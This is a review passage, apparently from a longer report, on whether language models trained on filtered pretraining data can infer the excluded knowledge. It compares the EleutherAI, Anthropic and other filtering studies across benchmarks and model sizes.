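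Models trained on ordinary text may need to be quite large before they can combine facts at all. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each, then tested them with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each of them with a different person born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of those other three people. Without written reasoning, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter standard transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Some failures with facts from training may therefore come from a general weakness at two-step inference without writing out the steps, and not only from difficulty recalling the facts.

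Large commercial models have since become much better at it. In January 2023 Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He proposed a test question that asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, put the question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 128 times each, and both gave the right answer every time. He also built a larger set of questions from facts that models learn in pretraining, choosing combinations that they were unlikely to have memorised:

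| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after the question to give the model more computation before it answered. The filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-step score from 18% to 34%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its written reasoning, so he suppressed it indirectly, and he says there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its results.

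These scores show rapid progress but do not isolate the effect of size. The companies do not publish parameter counts for these models, and the models also differ in training data and methods. Opus 4 also scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. The overall trend may matter more than its cause for predicting what a future filtered model could infer. The drop from 60% at two steps to 34% at three and almost nothing at four resembles the toy calculation for long inferences.

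### From hidden cities to hazardous knowledge

In the hidden-city experiment, the models already had a great deal of information about Paris and only had to learn that City 50337 was another name for it. Picking one city out of 4,000 takes 12 bits of information, and a model that has made the connection can use everything else it has learned about the city. A model trained without any text on scurvy has no such information to draw on. It would have to reconstruct the facts themselves, and a textbook chapter on the disease, with its case histories, doses and dates, contains far more than 12 bits.

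Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside a model. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. A model represents its input internally as long lists of numbers. They found that fine-tuning a single layer on these tasks had much the same effect as adding one fixed list, called a steering vector, to those numbers. When they trained a steering vector directly and added it only where the code name appeared, the model also answered questions about the hidden city or function.

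Wang, Engels and colleagues hypothesize that the model already represents the concept, and that training finds a way to steer towards it. If so, the training connects a label to existing knowledge and creates little new knowledge. However, the vectors they trained had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between how the model represents "London" and how it represents the code name. The effect was also fragile. When they fine-tuned every layer instead of one, Gemma almost completely failed to answer questions about the hidden cities and functions.

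The function *x* + 883 shows that a model can do somewhat more than identify a familiar concept. Its training data probably never described that function, but the model had learned addition and the number 883 and could combine them. Some excluded knowledge may also be a combination of familiar things, like the chain from diet to bleeding gums. The experiments give more reason to expect a model to recover a missing connection between familiar things than to recover many details about something unfamiliar.

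A hidden fact must also help the model predict its training text, or training won't push the model to infer it. The cities met this condition by design, but James Lind's oranges and lemons do not, because knowing about them makes hardly any sentence outside accounts of his trial easier to predict.

When a fact leaves traces in other text, they will usually be sparser than in these experiments. If each statement takes 30 tokens, the 5,045 statements about Paris come to about 150,000 tokens, which would be one part in 3.6 million of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filtered biology models. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of hints that would work, which a developer would need to know to decide how much adjacent data to remove.

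These results are harder to apply to filtering because they come from fine-tuning, whereas filtering takes place before pretraining. GPT-4o could not join two facts it had learned in fine-tuning, but models could often join a fine-tuned fact to one from pretraining, and the best model in Greenblatt's tests joined two pretraining facts 60% of the time. Pretraining may present a fact in many more contexts, including as the second step of an inference, which the small model of Zhang and colleagues required. Since a filtered model learns its permitted facts in pretraining, tests on pairs of fine-tuned facts probably underestimate how well it could join them. The hidden-city experiment probably overestimates this ability because its hints were concentrated and its answers were familiar.

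## The 6.9-billion-parameter biology filtering experiment

In the experiments on hidden cities and invented people, researchers fine-tuned already trained models on documents they had written themselves. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead filtered a real pretraining corpus and trained models on it from scratch. They published the study, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They tried to remove the biology most relevant to biological weapons and keep the rest. If a model with 6.9 billion parameters can work out the missing biology from related text, the models trained on the filtered corpus should still do well on closed-book questions about that biology.

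The researchers chose to filter out biothreat proxy knowledge, which is published biology that correlates with dangerous expertise but is harmless enough to test openly. This choice let them release their models and describe their results in detail.

### The filter

The researchers began with 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. They gave 15,231 of these to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and prompted it to list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing two or more of them.

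A keyword list cannot distinguish a virology paper from a news story that mentions the same virus, so the researchers added a classifier as an optional second step. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimated the probability that each flagged document contained proxy knowledge, and a document returned to the training data only if that probability was below about 1%.

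The researchers applied these steps separately to the two stages of training. Pretraining used mostly web text, and a shorter final stage, called annealing, used a mixture with more science. The strong filter used the keyword list alone in both stages. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining text the same way but let ModernBERT review the flagged annealing documents, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. The researchers replaced the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

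They also trained a model with an extra-weak filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge. The filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

The keyword list caught 98% of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the forget domain, depending on the test set. The list included general terms such as "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). Even the weak filter removed a review of Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

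The filters therefore removed a good deal of related biology along with the forget domain. The experiment is a less demanding test of filtering than it first appears, because the filters also removed some of the information a model might have used to reconstruct the missing knowledge.

### The models

Every model had the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. The researchers trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and the rest included scientific papers, Wikipedia and a large collection of worked questions and instructions. The researchers used more scientific text than is usual for annealing so that the unfiltered twin would learn the forget domain.

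The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the standard test of proxy knowledge, and used the rest of their computing budget to compare filters. A $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining runs. The filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

### Two versions of the test

The standard test, WMDP-Bio, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 four-option questions on topics such as virology and the use of viruses to carry genes into cells. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, probably because question writers tend to qualify the correct answer and keep the wrong ones short. For example, someone who has never heard of scurvy could guess why lemon juice cured sailors if the options were "its sourness", "its colour", "its sugar" and "its vitamin C, which the body needs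 to make sound collagen".

To find out how common such clues were, the researchers gave three larger models the options without the questions. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, so the researchers removed those and kept the other 868 as a "robust" multiple-choice test.

The researchers also built a completion test, in which the model gets the question without the answer options, so it cannot compare them or look for the odd one out. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the text, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This format does not suit questions with answers such as "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

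### The scores

The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives exact results for each filter. The general average covers four tests. The best known is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the others measure physical common sense, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
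| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The filtered models lost little general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The researchers also plotted results for high-school and college biology separately, and they describe the effect on general abilities as minor. If the filtered models had also lost ordinary biology, their ignorance of the forget domain would be weak evidence about whether models can infer filtered knowledge, because they would have had nothing to infer it from.

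On the completion test, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. With 1,076 questions, chance could move its score by about 2.6 points either way, so its true score could be as high as 27%. Even at 27%, it would keep less than a fifth of the unfiltered model's 11-point advantage over guessing. The weakly filtered model could keep at most about two fifths of that advantage.

On multiple choice, the strongly filtered model scored 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The strongly filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and the weakly filtered model kept 50%. If the strongly filtered model had kept the same share on the completion test, it would have scored between 31% and 32%. It scored 24.4%, so whatever remained after filtering helped the model only when it could see the answer options.

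The filter may have removed exam-style documents, leaving the filtered models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the finished unfiltered and weakly filtered models on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after running the keyword filter over them. The robust score rose by about 2 points for both models and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

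### Where the remaining score comes from

The filtered models may have used clues in the answer options, learned from text that the filter missed, or inferred part of the answer from related biology. Several results suggest that they used the clues.

The strongly filtered model scored 49% on the 405 questions that larger models could answer from the options alone and 35% on the rest, so it had evidently learned many of the same shortcuts. Some clues remained in the other 868 questions, because the researchers excluded a question only if all three larger models guessed it correctly. Their published scores imply that the three models would get between 27% and 34% of these remaining questions right from the options alone, close to the filtered models' scores of 34% and 35%. The comparison is rough, because the larger models are probably better at exploiting clues, but a different model may find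 clues that these three missed.

The annealing stage raised the unfiltered model's robust multiple-choice score from 38.3% to 43.0%, but its completion score barely changed, from 36.1% to 36.3%. Some of the annealing text was exam-style questions, so the model may have gotten better at taking tests without learning much more of the forget domain. Google's Gemma 3 4B similarly beat EleutherAI's unfiltered model by 9 points on multiple choice but did no better on completion.

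EleutherAI's researchers also adjusted the models' internal representations to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. The same adjustment worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions but not on completion questions. Thirty-two questions are too few to teach a model much virology, and the researchers suspect that the adjustment brought out general tricks for choosing among options.

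It is harder to rule out that the filters missed relevant text. The researchers did not measure how much proxy knowledge passed the filters in the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. Their 98% figure comes from labelled papers, rewritten versions of those papers and a sample of web pages, which are less varied than the real corpus. Every version of the filter also let through any document with fewer than two listed terms, however much it revealed in plain language.

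But if the models had learned many facts from such documents, they should have done better on the completion test, as the unfiltered model did. A stricter filter should also have lowered the multiple-choice score. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, yet the model trained on the strongly filtered data scored 1.4 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. The filters probably did miss some text, but that does not seem to account for most of the remaining score.

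Full reconstruction faces the same objection. A model that had inferred the missing facts during training should usually assign the correct answers higher probability than the wrong ones, even without seeing them side by side. A weaker kind of inference could still help, but only on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model has never read about scurvy and must choose what the sailors' diet lacked from vitamin C, insulin, chlorophyll and haemoglobin. Ordinary knowledge of nutrition rules out the last three. The model has reached the right answer from adjacent data, but only because the question listed it. A person who already had the right answer on a list of four would gain much less from such a model than someone starting with nothing.

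Elimination of this kind is hard to distinguish from test-taking tricks, since both rely on the options. One check would be to give the filtered models the options without the questions, as the researchers did with the larger models. If the filtered models still scored near 34%, they would be gaining nothing from the questions, and inference about the subject would be an unlikely explanation. If their scores fell to 25%, their original scores would have to depend on something they knew about the subject.

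The extra-weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter and about a fifth as many annealing documents, but produced 59% of the strong filter's effect on the completion score. This supports the exposure view's claim that a small part of the corpus supplies most of the specialised facts. The rest of the effect came from removing documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless. Those documents may have stated some of the tested facts or contained background from which the model inferred them, and the scores fit both explanations.

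### Training on false biology

The researchers also tried to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further by training them on false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the labelled proxy papers in two ways. The milder version replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The stronger version kept each paper's topic but replaced the substance with jumbled high-school cell biology, producing near-nonsense. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing text of strongly filtered models.

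The researchers expected the false papers to lower scores on proxy knowledge, since an earlier and smaller experiment by Anthropic had succeeded in planting false beliefs. Instead, the papers often raised the scores, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them improved on filtering alone.

Text can be wrong about a subject and still teach a model which words belong together. For example, a false article might state that too much vitamin C causes scurvy. A model trained on it would learn the wrong cause, but may well choose vitamin C when a question about scurvy includes it as an option. EleutherAI's researchers similarly speculate that "biology-flavored" text made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which let them exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that the false papers contradicted one another too much to give the models any coherent false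 belief, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately.

If false papers can raise a score, a score somewhat above chance is poor evidence that a model has reconstructed the true facts. The filtered models had read a lot of real biology outside the forget domain, and knowing its vocabulary could have helped them in the same way. The experiment does not show how many of their 9 or 10 points above chance came from that vocabulary. Some true information may also have survived the rewriting, especially in the milder version, where the researchers told Claude to leave common knowledge alone.

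### A second test at Anthropic

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of documents without repeating any text. They describe the model size in the main comparison only as "medium".

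Chen and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, a reduction of one third. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, in predicting prose and code, or on the ordinary chemistry and biology questions they considered most at risk if the filter removed too much. Mathematics results varied more, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others.

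EleutherAI's filters removed more of the advantage over chance on multiple-choice questions than Anthropic's did, 42% with the strong version and 50% with the weak one. The two projects differ in subject, corpus, filter and probably model size, so no single factor explains the contrast. Anthropic's unfiltered model also did rather poorly on the subject, and scored well below the 46% that a model would get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report no completion test, so the 5.8 points above chance that remained after filtering could come from shortcuts, text the filter missed, or inference.

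Chen and colleagues' study does show that tests of a classifier can poorly predict its effect on a model trained on the filtered data. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, using a score that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how seldom it flags harmless text. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check after the small classifier. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score.

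Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. EleutherAI's 98% detection rate also comes from a labelled test set, which may differ from the real documents in the same way. A filter can score nearly perfectly on such a set and still miss important text in the corpus.

The remaining score could also reflect a limit that a better classifier would not remove. Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* suggests that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic's 2025 experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it, because a better filter might have lowered the score further without harming ordinary science.

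### The limits of a single model size

EleutherAI measured one forget gap for each filter and test, all at 6.9 billion parameters. The gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models was 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 on completion. Whether the gap would be wider or narrower at 70 billion parameters cannot be determined from these results. Chance-level completion scores at this one size are consistent with both the exposure view and the inference view, because a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too weak for the chains of reasoning that inference would require.

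The models were also undertrained for their size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model that Meta trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% on completion, compared with 43% and 36% for EleutherAI's unfiltered model. A filtered model of the same size with that much training might make better use of adjacent biology, but it would also be trained on more of the documents that the filter missed.

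Marosi and Antal found that general progress partly substitutes for the withheld data even as the deficit widens. If they are right, extrapolating from one model size is even riskier, because a single pair of models shows only the net result at that size.

The EleutherAI researchers list testing only one model size among the study's limitations. In EleutherAI's summary of the study, they call for work on "establishing scaling trends", which would let developers estimate how well a filter will work in more capable models. To help others continue the work, they released 18 models, many with copies saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these copies to track how the filtered and unfiltered models diverge during training, but not to measure the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford later studied that effect directly.

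## Filtering measured across model sizes in text models

EleutherAI tested filtering at only one model size. Two research groups have since trained matched series of filtered and unfiltered text models, one up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other up to 5 billion. Both found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subject as model size increases. But larger filtered models still predict text on that subject better than smaller ones do, so people who expect filters to fail on large models can cite the same results.

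### Measuring a compute slowdown

A gap in loss is hard to interpret by itself because each further improvement takes more computation than the last, so a gap of 0.1 represents a larger difference in computation between two good models than between two poor ones. Rathi and Radford therefore converted loss into computation. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each model's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it, with both scales logarithmic. From this plot, they read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's computation divided by that amount. At a slowdown of 30, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with a thirtieth of the computation.

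The models in the series are compute-optimal, meaning that the amount of training text is matched to the model's size. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a 61-million-parameter model about 1.2 billion tokens and a 1.8-billion-parameter model about 36 billion. The larger models in these results were therefore also trained on more text, which for the unfiltered models includes more medical text.

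### Medicine at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained their models on educational web pages, because even their largest models had done poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text. They defined medicine broadly, including diagnosis, treatment, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology. But they left in public health, epidemiology, psychology, childcare and non-medical biochemistry, so the training data still contained a lot of related material from which a model might reconstruct medicine.

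Document filtering and token filtering both became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

The figure of 7,000 is probably the rougher of the two, because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve past its smallest model. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the largest model's computation would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series has 61 million. The unfiltered match for the document-filtered model would have about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range.

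Document filtering did worse than token filtering, even though its classifier was more accurate at its own task. The token classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of documents, but the document classifier removed only 18% of all documents, so at least 59% contained some medical text and stayed in the training data. About half the tokens in the removed documents were not medical. In a separate test at 521 million parameters, the researchers varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both filters reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

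The largest models were also capable enough to be tested on exam questions. After training on general multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam and the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on non-medical subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. A completion test like EleutherAI's gave much the same result.

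Rathi and Radford also asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models health questions that people commonly search for online, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. In the main text, they report that the token-filtered models' answers were four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. A figure caption instead gives a factor of three for relevance and coherence, and up to twenty for correctness. Document filtering had a milder effect. All the models did about equally well on everyday non-medical instructions.

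When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and the one trained with removal described cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models interpreted "cold" as low temperature. Their training data still included plenty of biology, but they seem to have guessed from the ordinary meanings of words instead of reasoning from that biology.

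### What masking and removal leave behind

Suppose a token classifier marks "scurvy" but not "lemons" in the sentence "The surgeon treated scurvy with lemons". With masking, the model gets no training in predicting "scurvy", but the word remains in the context it uses to predict "lemons". Associating scurvy with lemons lowers the model's loss, so training strengthens the association. The model may therefore learn that lemons treat scurvy without learning to produce the word "scurvy". With removal, a placeholder replaces "scurvy" in the context, so the model learns only that the surgeon treated something with lemons.

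Removal should therefore leak less than masking. Both beat document filtering at every size that Rathi and Radford tried. They plot masking and removal separately at each size, but between the two they state a slowdown only for removal at 1.8 billion parameters, where it is more than 7,000-fold. In their fine-tuning tests at that size, removal also took about four times as much training to undo as masking.

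Loss is an awkward way to compare masking with removal. As Rathi and Radford point out, masking acts directly on the model's training to predict medical tokens, so a masked model may predict them badly whatever it has learned from reading them. Removal may also make a model seem to know less than it does. A model that has mostly seen placeholders instead of medical words may struggle with any passage that contains those words, even if it could have inferred what the passage says. Some of the 7,000-fold slowdown may therefore come from unfamiliar vocabulary. The exams and health questions are a useful check, and both kinds of token-filtered model did badly on them.

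Larger filtered models were better at recognising medicine. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. Small token-filtered models gave worse results than unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as the models grew. This may not be evidence of reconstruction, because the classifier may only need to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. To test this, they checked how well the models' representations distinguished neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model, but the researchers ran this test only at 61 million parameters.

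A second kind of leak affects every filter that selects text by subject, because text with no medical content can still improve a model's medical answers. For example, a statistics course might help a model interpret a drug trial, and a nutrition guide might help it advise a diabetic. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the masked model gave sensible general advice about diet and exercise but didn't address the eyes. It could have learned that advice from the wellness text that the filter was designed to keep.

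Rathi and Radford suggest filtering training examples by their measured influence on the forbidden capability instead of by subject. This would remove more of the text that contributes to the capability, but also some text that the developer wants to keep. *DETER* adds that influence scores only estimate what a model will eventually learn from the remaining text, so the model may still learn the excluded subject after careful selection.

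Labelling errors also let some of the targeted material through filters. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, in experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it made the model somewhat worse at everything else it learned. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective.

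The filter's error rate stayed the same as the amount of training text grew, so the larger models were trained on more medical text that the filter had missed. They still fell further behind the unfiltered models. Up to 1.8 billion parameters, neither this missed text nor inference from other text was enough to offset what the unfiltered models gained from training on medical text directly.

### Four specialised subjects at seven sizes

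The larger series comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues. They were developing a way to confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a network, and trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. Their specialised subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a family of programming languages that stood in for specialised software. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text at every model size.

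In the size series, the training data for the filtered models included virology but not cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp. The paper's description of the set-up shows that the growing gap is an average over those three subjects, though a blog post on the study describes it as a gap in virology.

Roland and colleagues measure a compute ratio, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. They recorded the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to it. They then used the curve to estimate how far through training the unfiltered model had been when it matched the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means halfway, which corresponds to a slowdown of 2. The ratios below are for the filtered models, as given on the study's project page, and the last column is calculated from them:

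| Parameters | General text | Virology (kept) | Excluded subjects | Slowdown on excluded subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.665 | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.581 | 1.7 |
| 200 million | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.540 | 1.9 |
| 400 million | 0.937 | 0.885 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 800 million | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.427 | 2.3 |
| 5 billion | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.419 | 2.4 |

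The ratio for the excluded subjects fell at every step, while the ratios for general text and virology stayed close to 1. The results for models up to 800 million parameters are averages of three training runs, but the two largest models had only one run each. The last drop, from 0.427 to 0.419, is too small to show whether the trend continued or levelled off.

These slowdowns are far smaller than 7,000, partly because the studies measure different things. Rathi and Radford compare a large filtered model with a much smaller unfiltered one that has finished training. Roland and colleagues compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size partway through training. Their unfiltered models also had far less to gain from text on the excluded subjects, which made up under 1% of the training data, whereas 18% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus were medical.

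The slowdown also grew by a factor of only 1.6 between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, although the larger model took about 10,000 times as much computation. If that rate continued, another 10,000-fold increase in computation would raise the slowdown from 2.4 to 3.8.

The compute ratio varies widely between subjects. Roland and colleagues give separate figures at 800 million parameters for a filtered model to which they had added virology through a small set of extra parameters. Its ratio was 0.10 on Lisp, 0.60 on nuclear physics and 0.72 on cybersecurity. The model predicted cybersecurity papers, which it had not been trained on, as well as an unfiltered model did almost three quarters of the way through its training. The Lisp ratio was already so low at this size that it can account for only about half of the further fall in the average up to 5 billion parameters, so the ratio for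 at least one of the other two subjects must also have fallen.

The results for Lisp and cybersecurity might differ because of how much related data remained. Cybersecurity papers share much of their content with ordinary computing, whereas Lisp has its own syntax. But the filter was also more thorough for Lisp. The researchers removed Lisp code from the general code collection, while for cybersecurity they excluded research papers in certain categories. They labeled whole datasets, so a web page about password security would have counted as general text. The filtered model may have inferred some cybersecurity knowledge from computing text, or it may have learned it directly from pages like that one.

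In a separate experiment at 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, so the filter let half the specialised text through as general text. Training directly on that text brought the filtered model most of the way back to the unfiltered one. Its ratio on the excluded subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the fully filtered model of that size in the main series, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same subjects.

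The researchers also looked at individual words in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model mainly on specialised terms, such as "scission" in a sentence about nuclear fission, and predicted ordinary words about as well, which fits the exposure view.

### Why both sides can cite the same results

The exposure view predicts a growing slowdown, and both series showed one. But Roland and colleagues caution in the blog post that larger filtered models are still better at the excluded subjects in absolute terms.

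The scaling exponents introduced earlier show how both can be true. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss is *A*·*C*^(−*b*) and a filtered model's is *A*·*C*^(−*c*), where *C* is training computation, *A* is a constant and *c* is smaller than *b*. The slowdown is then *C*^(1−*c*/*b*).

As an illustration with invented exponents, let *b* be 0.10 and *c* be 0.07. The slowdown is then *C*^0.3:

| Computation *C* | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Gap in loss | Slowdown |
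|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631*A* | 0.724*A* | 0.093*A* | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.398*A* | 0.525*A* | 0.127*A* | 16 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.158*A* | 0.275*A* | 0.117*A* | 250 |

From the first row to the second, the filtered model's loss falls by more than a quarter, while the slowdown rises from 4 to 16. The falling loss can support worries about misuse, and the growing slowdown can support the case for filters.

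In the last row, the gap in loss starts to shrink while the slowdown keeps growing. This happens only because both losses approach zero in this simple formula, so the gap between them must eventually shrink. Loss on real text can't reach zero because some of the text is unpredictable, but the gap can shrink in the same way as both models approach the lowest possible loss. A shrinking gap in loss is therefore weak evidence of reconstruction unless the slowdown also shrinks.

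A slowdown can also grow while the gap in loss stays the same. If the gap in the table had stayed at 0.093*A* from the first row to the second, the slowdown would still have risen from 4 to about 8, because the same improvement in loss takes more computation when the loss is already lower.

This matters for *DETER*, which followed Rathi and Radford in using medicine as the forget domain. Its models ranged from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answers to medical questions and converted it into a loss. The table shows how much higher this loss was for filtered models than for unfiltered ones:

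| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap hardly changed as models grew when documents were filtered. It widened with token removal, but part of the jump at the largest size is probably because the researchers removed 20% of tokens there and 15% at the other sizes. A constant gap can still produce the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found, so the document-filtering result is compatible with theirs, but it suggests that their conclusion depends partly on the choice of measure. *DETER*'s document-filtered models alone give no sign that filtering becomes more or less effective with size.

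It is less clear what a falling loss means for misuse. A larger model may predict medical papers better because it has learned how scientists write, without having learned any medicine. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models had lower loss on medical text than their smaller ones but still scored around chance on the two medical exams. Even larger filtered models could gain knowledge that the exams would detect, but the loss curves alone are not enough to predict at what size.

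### From small models to frontier models

Applying these trends to frontier models, the most capable commercial models, requires extrapolating far beyond the measured range. The largest model in the three studies has 5 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Training EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter models took almost eight times as much computation, but they provide only one point on the curve. A U-shaped curve could turn upwards anywhere above these sizes.

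These models were also too weak to test the inference view fairly. Allen-Zhu found that standard models of 8 billion parameters could barely combine two facts without written reasoning, even with both facts in the prompt. Rathi and Radford's exams didn't allow written reasoning either, because the models had to give an answer letter immediately. A filtered model of 1 or 5 billion parameters would also have to recall the facts, and often combine more than two. Both the inference and exposure views would therefore predict its failure to reconstruct medicine or nuclear physics. The studies do count against a stronger version of the inference view, in which reconstruction increases steadily with size, starting with the smallest models.

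The evidence about size also comes almost entirely from loss. Rathi and Radford ran their exams only at 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues measured only loss. *DETER* comes closest to measuring question answering at several sizes, but it also uses a form of loss, because the accuracy of such small models can stay near chance. A more informative measure would be the number of closed-book questions a filtered model answers correctly at each of several larger sizes, on a test that its unfiltered twin can pass.

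Medicine may also be easier to separate from related subjects than the topics developers most want to exclude. It has a large vocabulary of its own, and a token classifier can often recognise it from a single word and its context. Even so, the loss of *DETER*'s largest token-filtered model was 1.01 higher than the unfiltered model's on biology questions, compared with 0.12 higher on other subjects. Text about a dangerous branch of biology may use mostly the same words as the text a developer wants to keep. If the two are as hard to separate as Anthropic suggests they might be, a developer would have to choose between a filter that leaves useful clues in the training data and one that damages the model's knowledge of ordinary science.

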